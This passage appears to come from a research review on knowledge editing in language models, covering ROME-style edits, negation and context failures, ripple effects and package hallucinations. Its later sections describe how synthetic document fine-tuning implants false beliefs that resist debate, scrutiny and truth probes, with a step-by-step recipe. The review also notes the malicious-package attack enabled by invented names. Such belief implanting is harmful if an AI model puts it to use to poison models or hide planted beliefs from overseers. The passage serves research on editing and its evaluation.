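FT-M's realistic scores on zsRE and QAEdit are close to its 60% on HalluEditBench. This suggests that its score fell on HalluEditBench mainly because the model had to write the answer unaided, and that real errors may be no harder to edit than the facts in the older sets. Earlier scores based on supplied tokens, including many in the research on adaptors, are therefore probably too high.

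Teacher forcing can cause problems in editing as well as in testing. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Atomic-Fact Recall via Focused Views in Unstructured Knowledge Editing*, found that models edited to learn a whole passage could often recite it but failed on separate questions about its facts, especially those near the end. During such an edit, the model predicts each sentence with all the earlier ones in view, which makes the later facts easier to predict and weakens the training signal for them.

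Wu and colleagues found that, before any editing, Qwen2.5-7B's prediction error fell steadily towards the end of the passages. The error also fell when they shuffled the sentences, so the drop was not simply due to later sentences being easier. Their remedy randomly shifts the model's record of where the preceding text is during editing, which makes that text less useful for predicting what follows. This improved recall of single facts with all five editing methods they tried.

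### Negation and true-or-false questions

An edit can also make a model give the intended answer for the wrong reason. *Is Model Editing Built on Sand?* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) tested nine recent methods that, like ROME, rewrite selected weights. One edit changed Danielle Darrieux's mother tongue from French to English. The edited models completed both "The mother language of Danielle Darrieux is" and "The mother language of Danielle Darrieux is not" with "English".

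The researchers then reversed the edit and taught the models that her mother tongue is *not* English. The models still tended to answer "English", with or without "not" in the question. All nine methods failed the negation test on all four data sets, in both Llama-3-8B and Qwen2.5-7B.

This fits the way ROME works, because "is not" comes after the subject's name and so can't affect the edited value. Later layers could still respond to "not", but ROME searches only for a value that makes the model produce "English", and the search includes no case in which "English" would be wrong. Liu and colleagues compare the result to an adversarial attack, a tiny change to an input that forces a chosen output without changing the input's meaning.

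The negation test may exaggerate the problem. People seldom write sentences saying what someone's mother tongue is not, and even an unedited model could easily finish such a sentence with the true language. A fair test would compare how the same model handles negated versions of edited facts and of facts it learned in ordinary training.

The true-or-false test is harder to dismiss. Liu and colleagues asked the edited models whether the statement "The mother language of Danielle Darrieux is English" was true, and all the editing methods did much worse than on the original question. A model passes the standard editing test if it names Röntgen as the first physics laureate, but it would be a poor fact-checker if it also rejected the statement that he was.

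### When earlier text brings back the old answer

People usually ask a question after other text, so *Context-Robust Knowledge Editing for Language Models* (Park, Choi and colleagues, 2025) introduces CHED, a test set that puts a sentence before the edited prompt. An edit counts as successful only if the model's next 50 tokens contain the new answer and not the old one. The results below are for Llama-3-8B after 1,000 MEMIT edits, illustrated by an edit that changes Michael Jordan's sport from basketball to soccer.

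| Sentence before the prompt | Example | Successful edits |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | | 90.9% |
| Names the subject | Jordan's reputation as an athlete | 86.4% |
| Names something linked to the old answer | FIBA, the basketball federation | 72.7% |
| Names the old answer | how he took up basketball at school | 46.4% |
| Names the new answer | athletes who give up soccer | 93.6% |

Mistral-7B showed the same weakness, with success falling from 86.5% to 50.5% when the sentence named the old answer. Sentences built around random words lowered success less than sentences related to the old answer, so the extra text alone doesn't explain the drop. The related sentences also lowered success more when they appeared as a user's message than when they were plain text before the prompt.

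The strict scoring accounts for some of these failures. If the preceding sentence is about basketball, a model might sensibly mention basketball again while giving soccer as Jordan's sport, and CHED would count that as a failure. The edits also replace true facts with false ones. Text about Jordan's life is evidence that he played basketball, so a model that goes back to the old answer is following correct evidence. For a true correction, most text about the subject would support the new answer.

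A true correction is most clearly at risk in a conversation where someone has already stated the error. That would be the equivalent, for edited weights, of the parametric bias found with real documents.

Park and colleagues' own method, CoRE, puts distracting words in front of the prompt while it computes the edit, and penalises differences between the resulting internal vectors. When the old answer was mentioned first, CoRE raised success from 46.4% to 55.4% in Llama and from 50.5% to 63.0% in Mistral. A fine-tuning method reached 67.0% in Llama but badly damaged the model's general abilities.

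### Ripple effects

Changing one fact should change others that depend on it. In an example from HalluEditBench, a model still names Ilya Sutskever as the chief scientist of OpenAI, and an edit corrects this to Jakub Pachocki. The model's answer to "Where was the chief scientist of OpenAI born?" should then change from Russia to Poland, although the edit did not include a birthplace. Researchers call such consequences ripple effects.

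*Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models* (Cohen, Biran and colleagues, 2023) introduced RippleEdits, a benchmark of 5,000 edits with questions about what should follow from them. The editing methods often failed to update related facts, and a simple baseline that stated the new fact in the prompt scored best. Results on HalluEditBench were similar for questions with two to six steps. Stating the fact in the prompt marginally improved on the unedited model's answers, while the other methods mostly made them worse.

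An edit may fail to spread for at least two reasons. The model may have memorised the answer to a two-step question directly, without working through the first step. Huang and colleagues suspect this because the unedited models got some multi-step questions right while failing the single-step questions they depend on. The order of computation could also matter. If the middle layers recall facts about a person when they process that person's name, "Pachocki" may emerge too late for those layers to look up where he was born. Stating the fact in the prompt puts his name where those layers can process it.

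It is also often unclear what should change. *Believe It or Not* (Slocum, Minder and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a model that learns that gravity follows an inverse cube law. Should it conclude that the Earth's year has a different length, or that some other mechanism preserves it? *Fundamental Problems with Model Editing* (Hase, Hofweber and colleagues, 2024) makes a general objection. It treats editing as a case of belief revision, which philosophers have debated for decades, and says that the far-reaching consequences of an edit are extremely hard to determine. A benchmark for ripple effects can therefore only test consequences that somebody can write down with confidence.

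Edits that correct real errors avoid part of this difficulty, because the facts determine which related statements are right. But the editor still has to find out which of the model's other answers depended on the error. A model that wrongly believes Marie Curie won the first Nobel Prize in Physics, awarded in 1901, may also date her prize to 1901, in which case the correction has to change that date too. Or it may correctly date her prize to 1903 while still believing she won the first one, in which case the correction should leave the date unchanged.

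### Reasoning with several corrected facts

In *Tracking the Limits of Knowledge Propagation*, Feng, Chen and colleagues (2026) introduced TRACK, a benchmark of 1,500 questions divided equally between chains of Wikidata facts, programming tasks and mathematics problems. Each question required four or five facts, and they asked a model about each fact ten times. They counted a fact as unknown if the right answer wasn't the model's most frequent reply. The model then attempted the full question with its unknown facts supplied.

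The percentages below are for replies that reached the right final answer by reasoning that included every required fact.

| Model | Wikidata, without / with the facts | Programming, without / with the facts |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen-3, 1.7 billion parameters | 4.5 / 83.6 | 17.4 / 18.3 |
| Qwen-3, 8 billion parameters | 10.3 / 77.7 | 27.2 / 27.8 |
| Llama-3.2, 11 billion parameters | 12.5 / 13.1 | 18.7 / 18.1 |
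| GPT-4.1-mini | 22.9 / 70.8 | 35.9 / 36.8 |

Supplying the facts greatly improved the Wikidata results for three of these models, but Llama-3.2 hardly benefited. Even when both were given the facts, this 11-billion-parameter model trailed one with 1.7 billion by 70 points. That is odd, and the prompt format may partly explain it.

No model gained much in programming, where the facts concerned the current way to call a software library. o4-mini, a reasoning model, used all the required facts in 77% of its replies, but only 41% of its replies both used them all and produced a working program. Nearly half of the replies that used every fact therefore failed for some other reason. Feng and colleagues also warn that supplying facts can make performance worse. When the prompt contained only the relevant facts, most of the drops for simple insertion were small enough to be chance. The drops were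 larger when the prompt also contained facts meant for other questions. With facts from 500 questions in the prompt, the smallest Qwen model fell from 83.6% to 22.2% on Wikidata, though GPT-4.1-mini stayed at 70.8%.

Fine-tuning on the same facts barely helped. It left the 8-billion-parameter Qwen at 10.4% on Wikidata, compared with 77.7% when the prompt contained the facts. The experiment didn't include ROME or AlphaEdit, but it adds to the evidence that a model reasons more readily with a fact in its prompt than with one added to its weights.

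TRACK can't show whether corrections to false beliefs are harder to reason with than new facts. For most unknown facts, the share of right replies was close to zero. Ten identical wrong answers also give a share of zero, so the measure doesn't support Feng and colleagues' inference that the models were aware they didn't know the answer. Some of these facts could have been firm false beliefs. Many others probably concerned events after the models' training, for which a model may have an outdated answer or none.

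### Editing away invented software packages

In *Mitigating Package Hallucinations in Large Language Models via Model Editing*, Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tried to correct a real error: language models that help programmers sometimes recommend software packages that don't exist. An attacker can register a malicious package under the invented name and wait for someone to install it. When the researchers asked Llama-3.1-8B for Python packages to work with a European weather centre's tools, it listed real packages such as cffi and iris alongside invented ones such as pyeawr.

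ROME doesn't suit this kind of error, because the prompt has no single subject whose key an edit could use, and there is no single right answer to replace the wrong one. The researchers' method, BOUND, first finds the matrices that most affect the model's preference for invented package names over real ones. It then trains small LoRA modules there to make the real names more likely and the invented ones less likely, while keeping other replies the same.

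They tested it on versions of DeepSeekCoder, Qwen3 and Llama-3.1, and measured how far it reduced the share of invented packages in different tasks.

| Task | Reduction in the rate of invented packages |
| --- | --- |
| Recommending packages, prompts used for the edit | 79.9% |
| Recommending packages, new prompts | 65.4% |
| Suggesting an installation command | 34.0% |
| Writing code | 12.8% |

These are relative reductions, so if 20% of the packages had been invented in every task, about 4% would still be invented on the edited prompts and 17% in written code. The edited models had learned something general about package names, since they improved on new prompts too, but most of the benefit disappeared when they wrote a program instead of a list. An invented name is most likely to do harm in code, because a programmer or an automated agent may run it without reading it closely.

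Several of the competing methods reduced invented packages partly by making the model recommend fewer packages of any kind. A test that counts only errors would score this as an improvement, just as it would for a model that stops making factual errors because it stops answering.

### Three measures of belief depth

Slocum and colleagues combine many of these concerns in one framework. They define belief depth as how much an implanted fact behaves like one the model learned in its original training, and they measure it in three ways.

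- **Generality** is whether the model uses the fact in tasks that don't mention it. After learning that bakers normally bake cakes at 450°F instead of 350°F, does it program a smart oven accordingly? Does it adjust its advice on safety in commercial kitchens, or its estimate of what bakeries spend on maintaining their ovens?
- **Robustness** is whether the model keeps to the fact under pressure. The tests include a warning that its training contained something false, a request to find the error in a text that asserts the fact, and a four-turn debate with another model that argues against it.
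- **Internal representation** is whether the model's internal activity for the fact resembles its activity for true statements. The researchers check this with probes, which are simple classifiers trained to tell true statements from false ones.

Researchers compared three ways of implanting a fact in Llama 3.3 70B. For prompting, they had Claude write 20 system prompts meant to be as convincing as possible, then used the one that worked best. For AlphaEdit, they broke a detailed account of the fact into single-sentence edits. The third method, synthetic document fine-tuning, trains the model on many generated documents that all presuppose the fact.

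1. The researchers start with several paragraphs describing a world in which the fact is true, with background, reasons and consequences.
2. A language model proposes types of document, such as news articles, textbooks and academic papers, and then specific ideas for each type. It writes the documents and revises them once. The result is 40,000 documents of about 500 tokens each.
3. The researchers put a short tag in front of every document and mix in 40,000 ordinary web pages. Without these two steps, the trained model tends to bring up the fact in unrelated conversations.
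4. They fine-tune a LoRA module on the mixture, much as if it were ordinary training text.

Generating the documents for one fact cost about $80 with the model they mainly used. That is cheap compared with retraining, but the method takes much more work than a ROME edit.

### How the three methods compared

AlphaEdit did poorly on all three measures. It often implanted one aspect of a fact without making the model's related answers coherent, and adding more rewordings of each edit didn't consistently help. The comparison is somewhat unfair because AlphaEdit links a subject to a short answer and isn't designed for a story with many parts. Splitting a story into such links loses context, and longer sentences make the subject's key less precise. Still, a correction that people want a model to act on will often be more complicated than a name or a date.

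Prompting generalized well. The prompted model used the false fact in code and estimates about as readily as the fine-tuned model did. But its answers changed substantially when the researchers told it to rely on common sense and first principles, and it often abandoned the false fact in debates.

The model fine-tuned on documents usually maintained its position in both situations and sometimes tried to persuade its opponent. To check whether it was only pretending to believe the false fact, the researchers told an unmodified model to pretend that the fact was true. The unmodified model did well on direct questions but, unlike the fine-tuned model, did poorly when also told to scrutinise its reasoning.

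More reasoning didn't undo the implanted beliefs either. Slocum and colleagues implanted six false facts in Qwen3-32B, then made it reason for up to 1,200 tokens before answering and told it to look for contradictions. The amount of reasoning made almost no difference, and the model rarely reversed a view it had reached early in its reasoning. Beyond 1,200 tokens it repeated itself. Models that can reason productively for longer might behave differently.

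The probe results were more mixed. After either prompting or training on synthetic documents, standard probes of the model's internal representations classified most of the false facts as true and the original facts as false. Slocum and colleagues then ran a stricter test on a smaller Llama model that had learned 20 false and 20 true facts from synthetic documents. They trained probes specifically to separate the implanted falsehoods from true statements and tested them on facts left out of the probes' training. These probes caught most of the falsehoods, but missed all of those about events after the model's original training and three of the five about earlier events.

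A probe can detect a fact even if the model doesn't disbelieve it. The synthetic documents used more words expressing surprise than ordinary web text does, and the probe may have detected this difference.

### Four kinds of fact

The 24 facts in the main experiments fall into four classes, and comparing the classes comes close to testing whether it is easier to fill a gap in a model's knowledge than to replace an entrenched belief.

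| Class | Example of an implanted falsehood | What stands in its way |
| --- | --- | --- |
| After the training cutoff | Indonesia withdrew its application to join BRICS in January 2025 | no contradicting text |
| Before the training cutoff | Dustin Johnson turned down a move to LIV Golf in 2022 | some reports of what really happened |
| Subtle | Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane from the air | technical knowledge, on closer inspection |
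| Egregious | gravity follows an inverse cube law | basic science found in countless texts |

Synthetic documents worked well on most facts in the first three classes and least well on the egregious ones. A model trained on the claim that gravity follows an inverse cube law used that law to solve physics problems, but correctly identified it as false when asked to criticise a text that asserted it. So whether the model "believed" the claim depended on the task. Testing a correction only with direct questions would miss this inconsistency.

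The egregious facts also needed more documents. For most facts, the model began giving false answers after training on between 2,000 and 10,000 documents. By 10,000, it gave the subtle and pre-cutoff falsehoods on most direct questions, while its rate of giving the egregious ones kept rising with more documents. The model affirmed one egregious fact 80% of the time after training on 40,000 different documents, but only 50% of the time when the researchers instead repeated 2,000 documents many times. Repetition had little effect on the more plausible facts.

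Slocum and colleagues also tried to use the model's original answers to predict how well training would work. For each fact, they measured the probability the unedited model gave the false option in a multiple-choice question, then fitted a curve relating that probability to the results after training. The curve explained nearly 60% of the variation on most of their tests. We would expect this pattern if prior odds determine how much evidence a model needs, even when the evidence comes from training documents instead of the prompt. But 24 facts are a small sample, and the curve doesn't show whether different kinds of document would work better for different starting probabilities.

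The post-cutoff class is also an imperfect stand-in for missing knowledge. The researchers chose surprising real events and implanted the claim that they hadn't happened, so the unedited model often favoured the false version already. The unedited model declined to answer about half of the open questions in this class, compared with a fifth for the trained model. The scores exclude these refusals.

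### From implanted falsehoods to corrected errors

All 24 facts were false, so we can only infer that synthetic documents would correct a model's real errors. The four classes of facts differ both in how firmly the model holds the old answer and in how badly the new one fits everything else it has learned. Both are extreme for the gravity claim. A model could hold a false belief about who won the first Nobel Prize in Physics just as firmly, but the correct answer, Röntgen, would fit what it has read about 1901, X-rays and Curie's later prizes. If egregious facts are hard to teach mainly because they fit poorly, true corrections should be easier than these experiments suggest, but they may be just as hard if the main cause is how firmly the model holds the old answer.

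In the experiments, it helped most when the training documents agreed with one another and stated the fact plainly. Realistic style mattered much less. Using many types of document worked no better than paraphrasing on direct questions, but it worked much better on indirect tests, where the model had to act on the fact. O'Neill and colleagues also found that varied examples protected earlier facts better than repeated statements did, which is another reason to vary the documents.

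The model accepted the false facts about equally often whether the documents named famous people and institutions, invented ones or none. In KScope, by contrast, the credibility treatment helped to correct false beliefs. The source may matter less when a model is trained on thousands of documents that agree than when it weighs a single text against its own answer. The difference may also come from KScope's instruction to trust the text, which the training documents lacked.
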